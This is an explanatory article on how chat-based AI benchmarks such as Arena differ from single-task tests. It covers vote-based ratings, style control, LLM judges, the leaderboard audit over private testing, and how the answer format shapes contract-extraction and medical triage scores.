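# Chat-based benchmarks and single-task tests of AI capability

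## What distinguishes a chat-based benchmark from a single-task test?

A chat-based benchmark scores an AI language model's answers to open-ended requests in conversation, using people's votes or another language model's judgments. A single-task test gives the model one kind of bounded task, such as finding a date in a contract, and checks each result against a fixed standard. Someone choosing a model for a particular job may have only its chat score. Whether that score can substitute for the missing test result depends first on how each kind of score is produced.

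A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. The text a user gives it is the prompt. Training on prediction alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further, largely on examples of good replies and on people's preferences between replies, until it responds to requests roughly as an assistant would. A benchmark is a standard set-up for comparing models, with a source of tasks and a rule for scoring the results.

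*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) defines a benchmark dataset as a curated selection of questions and answers. This fits traditional benchmarks, but chat-based benchmarks have no answer key, and some have no curated questions either. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) classifies benchmarks by whether their questions come from a fixed set or are newly collected, and by whether they are scored against known answers or by preference, either people's own or a model's approximation of it.

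| | Known answer | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed questions** | MMLU: multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects | MT-Bench: set conversational requests, with the model GPT-4 as judge |
| **Live questions** | Codeforces: regular programming contests with new problems | Chatbot Arena: visitors' own requests and votes |

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Its founders acknowledged that fixed questions with known answers are cheap to run and reproducible. They chose voting because such questions are not open-ended, fixed test sets can leak into models' training data, and many complex tasks have no definitive right answer. The last reason is a good one for essays and advice, but it is much weaker for a task like finding a date in a legal document, where there is usually a right answer that a lawyer can write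 down.

### What changes, and what can change separately

The designer of a single-task test chooses the requests, whereas Arena's users write their own. Chiang and colleagues offered no preset prompts so that the requests would be varied. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, with 77% of the conversations in English. Arena now has more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. Users' requests can differ a good deal from those a test designer would pick. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues analysed more than 580,000 real prompts from Scale Showdown, another site that compares models head to head, and found that legal professionals rely heavily on models for drafting and refining text. The designer of a legal test might well start with extraction instead, because it is much easier to mark.

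A chat-based benchmark can also involve more turns than a single-task test, which usually consists of one prompt and one answer. Arena users may keep chatting until they can pick a winner, but the conversations in the 2024 data averaged only 1.3 turns, so at least about two thirds ended after a single exchange.

The two also differ in how answers are judged. A single-task test has an answer key, and often a short program that compares each output with it. Arena's *How It Works* tells voters to decide which answer "best fits your needs", and those needs vary from voter to voter. Chiang and colleagues thought it impractical to hold so many strangers to one grading scheme, so they ask voters to choose between two answers rather than score each one. Only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

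Finally, the two evaluations produce different kinds of scores. A test gives the share of correct results, or something close to it, so a score of 90% is meaningful even if no other model is tested. An Arena rating comes from a statistical model fitted to all the votes. It is meaningful only relative to the other models on the list, so it can't be translated into a result such as 90% of dates found. If every model on the site became twice as accurate, the ratings might hardly change.

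These features often occur together, but they don't have to. Arena's web development leaderboard, which Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes, uses preference votes to judge a fairly narrow task, building websites to a user's request. The legal half of Scale Labs' PRBench benchmark has 500 open-ended requests, each with a list of criteria (the median is 17) that a judging model checks one by one. The judging model agreed with human experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other. By the definitions above, PRBench is chat-based because its requests are open-ended and a model does the judging, but grading against written criteria is much closer to using an answer key than voting is.

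The opposite combination, a single-task test that runs through a chat prompt, matters more here because it is so common. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 models to act as junior legal assistants. It gave each model a whole contract and one question at a time, such as when the contract takes effect, and told it to return only the sentences that answer the question or else the words "no related clause". Anyone could paste the same request into a chat window, but this is still a single-task test because lawyers had decided beforehand which passages were right.

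### One contract question, scored both ways

Suppose a company wants a model to find the termination date of each of its contracts. To test the model, the company's lawyers record the correct date for 200 contracts. The model gets every contract with the same instruction, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. If 180 are right, the score is 90%. That score is the model's single-task performance under the stated conditions, which include the wording of the instruction. Better wording might raise the score.

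*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) is a real data set of this kind. It contains 510 commercial contracts in which law students marked the passages relevant to 41 categories, more than 13,000 passages in all. Hendrycks and colleagues place finding a contract's end date at the lowest level of contract work, the "needles in a haystack" level. The students had 70 to 100 hours of training, and three further annotators checked each mark. Hendrycks and colleagues conservatively estimate the value of this labour at over $2 million. Answer keys can be expensive, which is a practical reason why people with a task of their own so often make do with someone else's broad benchmark.

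Even a question as plain as when a contract expires can be hard to test reliably. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, counted 24 contracts with no expiration date among the 102 that CUAD reserves for testing. The right answer for those is "none", so a system that always produces a date will get all 24 wrong. The older, specially trained model that Tekin examined returned at least one passage for 45.4% of the questions that had no answer, across categories. Small samples also make scores imprecise. Tekin calculates that 27 right out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 96%. By the same formula, 180 out of 200 narrows the range to roughly 85% to 93%, which may still be too wide to separate two good models.

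The score also has to be for the specific task in question. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested models on extracting 26 pieces of information from each of 24 contracts. They work for Onit, which makes the top-ranked system, Olava Extract, so the ranking deserves some caution. The differences within Olava Extract's own results are more informative. The paper reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's extractions that were right with the share of the right items it found. Olava Extract's overall F1 was 0.842, but it scored 0.977 on governing law and only 0.457 on how often payments fall due. A buyer interested in payment schedules would have learned very little from the overall score, even though it covered only contract extraction.

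On Arena, a user making the same request pastes in a contract and asks when it ends. Two anonymous models answer, and the user picks one or presses "tie" or "both are bad". If both models give the right date, the vote depends on something else, perhaps which explanation is clearer. If one of them is wrong, the user may not notice, since they did not already know the date. The rating combines this vote with millions of others, on requests for poems, Python code and holiday plans, so nobody can work out the success rate on termination dates from it.

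Arena lets readers narrow its leaderboards to prompts from experts or prompts associated with a chosen profession. This helps someone who wants a model for legal work in general, but it does not isolate one task. If the lawyers on Arena resemble those in the study by Gu and colleagues, a legal filter would mostly select drafting prompts. *How Do You Measure AI?*, a 2024 article in Communications of the ACM, similarly concludes that the leaderboard helps narrow down the candidates but does not settle which model is good at which task.

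Voters can reward useful information that an answer key doesn't cover. A reply might give the right date and add that the contract renews itself unless someone sends notice by March. A user may well prefer that reply, for good reason, but a program that compares dates would score it no higher. Arena also collects requests that no test designer thought of. It is a weak measure of date-finding because it pools all of this into one number.

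### From a score to a claim

An observed score describes particular answers on a particular occasion, such as 180 of these 200 dates being right. People usually go on to claim that the model can find termination dates, read contracts, or even reason about law. Kearns observes that AI researchers often report benchmark results as if they were abilities, whereas users do not care about any particular mathematics benchmark, only about whether the system can do mathematics.

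Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers had to test for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models by separating three parts of a benchmark. In GSM8K, a mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but are more doubtful when people read its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

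They reviewed the literature to find out how carefully researchers make this link, starting with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Of the 445, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned a contested notion such as harmlessness. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of most of these papers cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

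These percentages describe only what is written in the papers, and a benchmark can be sound even if nobody argued for it. The reviewers also had to make judgement calls, and agreement was moderate on the 46 papers that they coded twice (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it leans heavily towards tests with an answer key. Exact matching appeared in 81.3% of the benchmarks, human ratings in 13.0% and a judging model in 17.1%. So the weak link between score and ability is at least as much a problem for conventional tests as for chat-based ones.

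Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it is a modest step to infer that it can also solve textbook linear algebra, but the same score is not enough to show that it reasons like a human expert. Their method starts by asking whether the claim concerns a criterion, which can be observed directly, such as accuracy on a given kind of question, or a construct, which is an abstraction such as reasoning.

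In the contract test, the claim that the model will find termination dates in next month's contracts concerns what the company measured. It requires only that the 200 contracts covered the relevant types (content validity) and that the conditions of use resemble those of the test (external validity). The claim that the model will also find renewal terms concerns a different criterion, so it requires evidence that success on one goes with success on the other, which Salaudeen and colleagues call criterion validity. The claim that the model understands contracts is about a construct and is the hardest to support. It would require showing, among other things, that the score rises and falls with other measures of understanding and doesn't merely reflect the ability to spot dates near the word "expires".

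Under this scheme, someone who uses Arena ratings to choose a model for finding termination dates is relying on a measure of one criterion, voters' preferences across a vast mix of requests, to make a claim about another, accuracy on a single request. That inference may be justified, but supporting it would require scoring many models on both measures and showing that the higher-rated ones also find more of the dates.

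## How do votes on chat answers become a score, and what else do they measure?

In the earlier example, an Arena user pastes in a contract, asks when it ends and votes on the two answers. That vote passes through several filters and a statistical formula before it reaches the leaderboard, but nobody checks whether the date was right.

### From a vote to a rating

Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every publicly available model normally has about the same chance of being selected. At least one model in each pair must be public. The other may be an unreleased model under a codename, and Arena shares the result only with that unreleased model's developer.

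Arena then discards some votes. The *Leaderboard Changelog*, published when the site was called LMArena, describes two filters that the site strengthened in July 2025. The first uses a language model to look for users who tried to find out which models they were talking to, for example by asking their names, and affects less than 4% of votes. The second limits the number of copies of the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, but neither filter would remove the contract vote.

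Since May 2026 the leaderboard has also included votes from people who did not come to compare models. Arena collects these votes by turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena now estimates and corrects for both effects.

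Arena fits the remaining votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank competitors from paired comparisons. Each AI model gets one number, its Arena rating. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, the share of votes that A should win against B is

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64, so A should win 64% of the votes. With a lead of 8 points, A should win 1/1.955, or about 51%. Even a very large lead of 400 points gives only 91%. Two neighbours on the leaderboard may well be 8 points apart, but someone who tried both on 100 requests would prefer the higher-rated one only about 51 times.

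A program finds the ratings by adjusting them all together until the formula makes the recorded votes as probable as possible. With only two models, if A won 640 of 1,000 votes, the best fit is a gap of 100 points. With more models, the program can also compare two that voters never saw paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of their votes. This inference assumes that one number can describe a model's strength. A model that usually wins on code and loses on poetry gets a single rating somewhere in between.

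Only the difference d appears in the formula, so adding 500 points to every rating changes no predictions. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and researchers have to choose one. Chiang and colleagues set one model's value to zero. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which people voted on chat models that AI agents had trained, set the average to 1,000. With a fixed average, a model's rating falls when stronger models join, even though its answers haven't changed.

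### Ties and margins of error

Huang and colleagues, who fitted their ratings in the same way as Arena, counted a win as 1, a loss as 0, and both "tie" and "both are bad" as one half. An expected share of 64% can therefore mean 50 wins, 28 ties and 22 losses in 100 votes. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found that 27.5% were ties of either kind.

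Counting both kinds of tie alike makes sense for ranking models, but it discards the information a buyer would want most. If both models get the termination date wrong and the user notices, the result counts the same in the formula as if both answers had been excellent.

Votes are also only a sample of how people would vote, so each rating comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Under the formula, a model with n votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of roughly 347/√n points. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. At that minimum, the standard error is 11 points and the interval extends about 22 points either way. Reducing the standard error to 8 points takes about 1,900 votes, and separating two models that are 8 points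 apart takes roughly 7,000 direct votes between them. Ties reduce these numbers somewhat.

Unequal numbers of votes can also distort the scores. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of ranking systems in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only when each model had the same number of comparisons. Otherwise, a newer model could appear stronger than it was. Arena gives less weight to votes on pairs of models that are compared often, a method LMArena improved in July 2025. This corrects the balance between pairs, but it can't make up for missing votes, and it widens the intervals.

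Arena now publishes two ranks for each model. The raw rank is its position when models are sorted by rating, and the rank spread gives the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow. Suppose a model has a rating of 1,500, plus or minus 6, and its three rivals have 1,520, 1,508 and 1,495, each plus or minus 5. Its raw rank is third. Only the first rival's interval lies entirely above the model's, and none lies entirely below it, so the rank spread is second to fourth. The spread is the better guide for someone choosing between models because it reflects the uncertainty in the ratings.

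### Taking out length and formatting

In 2024 some small models ranked surprisingly high on Arena, and many people suspected that voters were rewarding long, neatly formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. (LMSYS is the research group in which Arena began.) It adds four measurements of style to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the program estimates the effect of style along with the ratings:

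expected share = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.00576d + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Without the γ terms, this is the earlier formula in different notation. The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, lists, headers and bold text, and each γ is a coefficient for how strongly that difference sways votes. For length, the program divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum, which gives a relative difference. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) give 20/1,020, or 0.02, whereas answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33. The program then rescales the results so that one unit of z is one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference for that feature.

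The table gives the coefficients from 2024. The last column shows the rating lead that would have the same effect on votes as each coefficient, calculated from the formula.

| Feature | Coefficient | Equivalent lead for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 points |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 points |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 points |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 points |

Of the four style features, length has by far the largest effect on votes. When two models have equal ratings, an answer that is one standard deviation longer should win about 56% of the votes. With all four features in the formula, Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Huang and colleagues note that the style-controlled ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025. In their own vote, the longer answer won 72% of the comparisons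 that had a winner.

A style-controlled rating predicts how people would vote if the two answers had the same length and formatting. In that case, a model with a 100-point lead still has an expected vote share of 64%, but the share falls to 58% if its answer is one standard deviation shorter than its rival's. So the controlled rating is less useful than the uncontrolled one for predicting which model users will prefer. It is probably the better guide for someone who wants termination dates and doesn't care how the answer looks, though it is still based on votes.

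The correction can remove too much. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational. Nobody varied the length of answers at random, so length may stand in for something else. On a reasoning question, for example, a step-by-step explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it better. The regression can then attribute some of the model's skill to length, which lowers the score of a model that is good at explaining.

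Style control also corrects too little, because it leaves in the effect of anything it doesn't measure, such as a warm or confident tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that recent models appeared more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and they extended the method to sentiment. Adding more style features would still not correct for factual errors, such as a wrong date. The effect of style also varies. Arena found different effects for answers that rely on web search, and in August 2025 it returned the leaderboard for those answers to the ordinary formula. Among voters in the first round of RSI Arena, the estimated coefficient for lists (0.294) was larger than the one for length (0.169), although both estimates were imprecise.

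### Replacing the voters with a model

Collecting thousands of votes takes days, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. The best-documented example is Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 requests. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how the benchmark's designers chose them. They grouped 200,000 Arena requests into more than 4,000 topics and used language models to check each request against seven criteria, including whether it was specific, whether it was complex and whether it required technical accuracy. They then took two requests from each of 250 high-scoring topics.

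For each request, the judge is given the tested model's answer and one from a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4. It first writes its own answer, then gives one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It repeats this with the order swapped, since judges can favour an answer because of its position. The 1,000 judgments per model cost about $25 in 2024. A Bradley-Terry fit turns them into an estimated win rate against the baseline.

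WildBench also uses an LLM judge to score answers to chat requests. Huang and colleagues ran version 2 with 1,022 requests, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with their human ratings.

A high correlation across models can hide a lot, as Arena-Hard's designers found when they compared their benchmark with Arena's ranking of 20 models in two ways. One was rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree. Arena-Hard scored 0.94 and the older MT-Bench scored 0.91, a seemingly small difference.

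The other measure considered whether each benchmark could tell the models apart. For every pair of models that Arena separated with confidence, a benchmark gained a point if it confidently ranked them in the same order, lost a point if it confidently ranked them in the opposite order, and got nothing if it could not separate them. A benchmark that matched Arena on 92 pairs out of 100, reversed 3 and could not separate 5 would score 89%. Arena-Hard scored 89.1% and MT-Bench only 26.1%, mostly because MT-Bench's 160 judgments left many models indistinguishable. The 20 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to much weaker open models, and a high rank correlation is easier to reach across such a range than among models of similar ability.

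Both measures concern whole models rather than single answers. LMArena says of automated judges in general that accuracy on individual votes suits tasks such as training, while rank correlation suits ranking models. A judge that is often wrong about individual answers can still rank models well, as long as its errors don't favour any particular model.

Language models used as judges sometimes favour models from their own developer. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge in Arena-Hard, agreement with Arena fell from 89.1% to 66.7%. Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 60.4 to 71.8, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku's rose from 41.5 to 56.1. Self-preference can't fully explain these changes, because the score of an unrelated model, Yi-34B, rose by more, from 23.1 to 46.6, and the Claude judge still ranked a GPT-4 model first. Arena-Hard's designers found that Claude was more lenient,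 especially in coding and mathematics, where it treated errors that ruined the answer as minor.

Judges also reward detail. When the designers prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things as thoroughly as possible, its win rate rose from 23.2% to 29.9% with the GPT-4 judge and from 28.0% to 40.8% with the Claude judge. Prompting it to be "chatty" also made its answers longer but hardly changed the scores, so these judges were responding to detail more than to length itself. More detail may be a real improvement for some users, but not for a company that wants only a date.

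These figures describe judges from 2024. Today's models are much more capable, but Arena now prefers a different kind of judge for predicting its voters' preferences. AutoEval, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to July 30, 2026, uses a reward model, which gives each answer a number instead of writing a verdict. Arena trained it on millions of past votes and found that it predicted people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a test on models released after its training data ended, AutoEval ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the live ratings. It picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when the true gap between them exceeded 10 points. Arena labels these ratings "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

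This is an impressive result, but AutoEval predicts votes, and training on votes rewards a model for reproducing voters' tastes, including any taste for confident wrong answers. A judge that catches an error most voters miss would mark the task more accurately but agree less with Arena.

### Errors that voters miss

Jung and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that preference votes tend to reward answers that seem helpful and only weakly penalise factual errors. If voters overlook errors, a real difference in accuracy between two models could appear smaller in their scores, and the Bradley-Terry formula can be used to estimate by how much.

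Suppose model A finds the right termination date in 95% of contracts and model B in 75%, and that their errors are independent. Only B is wrong on 23.75% of contracts, and only A on 3.75%. Suppose also that voters who notice an error always pick the other answer, and that voters who notice nothing choose at random. If voters noticed every error, A would win 60% of the votes and lead by 70 rating points. If they noticed one error in five, A would win 52% and lead by 14 points. If they noticed none, the two models would have the same rating, although B makes five times as many errors.

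The one-in-five rate is hypothetical, and the true rate must vary greatly. Someone who asks for a program can run it, and a lawyer may check a contract, but many wrong dates will go unnoticed because they are plausible. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors is likely to be plausible mistakes that go unnoticed.

Some real users may also choose at random. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts in their data that consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there". The two replies were often nearly identical, but users still picked a winner in 79% of cases. Greetings are only about 1% of the data, so they can't distort the ratings much on their own, but these votes suggest that many people pick a winner even when two answers look equally good.

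### The mix of questions

An Arena rating is an average over whatever people happen to ask. About 30% of the prompts that Jung and colleagues analysed concerned programming and other software or AI topics, well above what one would expect from the general public. Users asked how many r's there are in "strawberry" 205 times, with small variations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. It also notes that each prompt was limited to 12,000 characters, about 2,000 words of English, so at the time users could not paste in many commercial contracts. Arena has since opened a separate leaderboard for questions about uploaded PDF files.

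The mix of requests can decide which of two models ranks higher. Suppose model A wins 70% of votes against model B on programming and 45% on everything else. If programming makes up 30% of requests, A wins 52.5% overall and leads by 17 rating points. At 10%, A wins 47.5% and trails by 17. A law firm with no programming questions would prefer B by an even wider margin.

Arena's mix of prompts also changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The votes from ordinary chats that Arena added in May 2026 lean towards longer and harder requests, coding and instruction following. These changes especially affect comparisons between old and new models, because a model that has left the site was never tested on the newer requests. When Singh and colleagues simulated a shift in the mix with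 four models and two kinds of task, removing one model before the shift altered the order of the other three.

Arena's separate leaderboards by language, profession and difficulty reduce the problem, and researchers have even estimated ratings for individual prompts. But a narrower category has fewer votes, so its confidence intervals are wider. As of November 2025, for instance, Arena's expert category covered only 5.5% of prompts.

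Some people also vote dishonestly to raise or lower a model's score. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous.

### Testing many versions in private

Developers want to rank high on Arena, and the rules let them try several versions of a model there before releasing one. This caused a public controversy in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the publicly downloadable version to the site and promised new rules.

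Later that month Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of about 2 million Arena votes covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of its authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena and believed that the site was showing them too rarely. To find unreleased models, the researchers collected a random sample of battles from January to March 2025 and identified the developer of each codenamed model. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Including Arena's leaderboard for questions about images brought Meta's total to 43.

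Singh and colleagues argue that choosing the best of many versions inflates the published rating. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of 8 points. Chance will put some ratings above the true value and some below it. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the top-rated version will appear about 12 points too good on average. With 27 equal versions, the figure is about 16 points.

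Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation. Their main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions, while a summary box gives about 100 points for ten. In a published reply, Arena objected that they had chosen the simulation's spread of ratings arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Arena is right about noise, since by the rough rule above, 50 equal versions with 3,000 votes each would give about 14 points, and somewhat less once ties are included. For ten versions to give a gain of 100 points, they would have to differ by far more than random error. In that case, a developer who picks the best one has mostly found a better model, at least by the voters' standards.

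The audit also included a live experiment, which both sides cite. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. Two copies with intervals this wide will differ by about 12 points on average. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher rating benefits from that noise. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions, the ratings were 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

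A 12-point advantage is small in terms of votes (51.7% against 50%), but it matters because the models' scores are so close together. The advantage also shrinks as new votes come in. If the early votes stay in the calculation, an equal number of new ones will halve it on average.

The other half of the audit concerns the user prompts that developers receive when their models take part in battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, compared with 8.9% for all 41 fully open-source models together. Arena replied that open models account for 40.9%. Singh and colleagues have a separate category, at 29.7%, for models that people can download but that aren't fully open. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

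Old prompts are useful partly because some are repeated word for word, as 7.3% of those from December 2024 were in January 2025. To find out how much a developer could gain from old prompts, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, and also tested each on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

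| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the test score fell slightly. Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 requests with an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show that live ratings would rise as much. That is a fair objection about the size of the effect, but the experiment is still better evidence of how the two kinds of score relate than the dispute over private versions. Although it covers only one small model and one test with an answer key, it is direct evidence that training can greatly improve a chat-based score without improving the score on such a test.

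Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. They asked Arena to publish every private result, cap private versions (at three, for example), sample models fairly, remove open and proprietary models at equal rates, and disclose all removals.

Arena has adopted some of this. It now keeps a public list of retired models. In its reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the ratings as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived. Since September 2025, a broader rule has given any model that was tested anonymously a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough votes after its release. Developers can't stop a test of an already public model once it has begun.

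Arena's current rules still let developers test multiple versions before release, limited only by the site's capacity. Developers can withdraw a version during testing, and Arena sends them the results privately, so readers of the leaderboard can't tell how many versions a developer tried. While a rating is still preliminary, a lead of 10 or 15 points may be due only to picking the luckiest version.

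## How is a single task scored, and how much does the answer format matter?

A single-task test doesn't rely on voters to notice errors, but the tester needs a rule for deciding which of the model's answers count as correct. Changing that rule or the answer format may move the score on a whole test by only a few points, but in a recent dispute about medical advice, such a change moved the error rate on four emergency cases from 17% to 50%.

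### Letters, patterns and judges

The scoring method that takes the least compute works on multiple-choice questions and doesn't require the model to write anything. Suppose the question about a contract's termination date has four options, and C is correct. The tester gives the model the contract, the question and the options, followed by the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program compares the probabilities of the four letters. If C has the highest, the model gets the mark. This method suits base models, which may not follow an instruction to pick a letter, but it ignores everything else the model might have written. If the probabilities are 0.20 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.50 for "The", the program records B. If the model had been allowed to write, it would probably have begun "The agreement ends on" and might well have gone on to give the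 right date.

Testers can ask a chat model for a single letter, then use a short program to search the reply for A, B, C or D. A model that can answer correctly may still lose the mark if it writes the answer, such as a date, without its letter, or explains that the answer depends on something the question left out.

The third method lets the model answer freely and then finds the final answer in the text, a step called answer extraction. A simple program might take the last date in the reply. If the model writes that the contract ends on 31 March 2027 unless one party gives notice by 31 December 2026, the program will extract the notice date and mark a correct answer wrong. An LLM judge would have no trouble with that sentence, but a reply that doesn't commit to one answer is difficult for a judge to interpret.

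The tester also has to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended the exact reference level of urgency in 77.3% of its responses. The figure rose to 88.7% when the researchers also counted other levels they had listed beforehand as acceptable.

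### Where the 51.6% came from

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient) for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote each of 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then made 16 variants of each vignette by changing the patient's race and sex, and by including or omitting a friend's opinion and an obstacle to getting care, which gave 960 responses.

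The chatbot had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department at once. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the correct level for each vignette, or two neighbouring levels where both seemed reasonable. The prompt, reproduced in the study's supplement, required an explanation of up to 150 words, one letter and a confidence percentage. The chatbot had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

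Where D was the only acceptable answer, ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of 64 responses, or 51.6%. Those 64 responses came from four vignettes about two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot chose D all 128 times. Pooling all six conditions would give an error rate of 17%, so the 51.6% figure reflects two conditions, mostly asthma, rather than emergencies in general.

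In the published peer reviews, one reviewer criticised the forced letter and suggested letting the chatbot answer openly, then mapping its replies to the four levels. The same reviewer later pointed out that changing race, sex and so on barely affected the answers, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues listed the forced letter as a limitation. They defended standardised prompts as the only way to separate the effect of, say, race from differences in writing style, and argued that real users, who leave things out, would probably get worse advice. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". OpenAI has an obvious interest here, but researchers can test its objection.

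### Changing the format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the effect of format twice, with opposite results. Their first study, from March, used five leading models and 17 scenarios that language models had drafted under a physician's direction. The models saw each scenario both in a constrained format like the original one and as a message a patient might write, and they scored 6.4 points higher on the patient-style messages. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports accuracy of 63.6% in the constrained format and 70.1% with natural messages.

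This comparison changed several things at once, because the natural condition also dropped the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message) along with the forced letter, and some of its messages left out measurements. The researchers therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one element to see what it contributes. On the asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the emergency department in 0–24% of runs when they had to give a letter, but in 100% when they could answer in their own words. The two Claude models did no worse when they had to give a letter.

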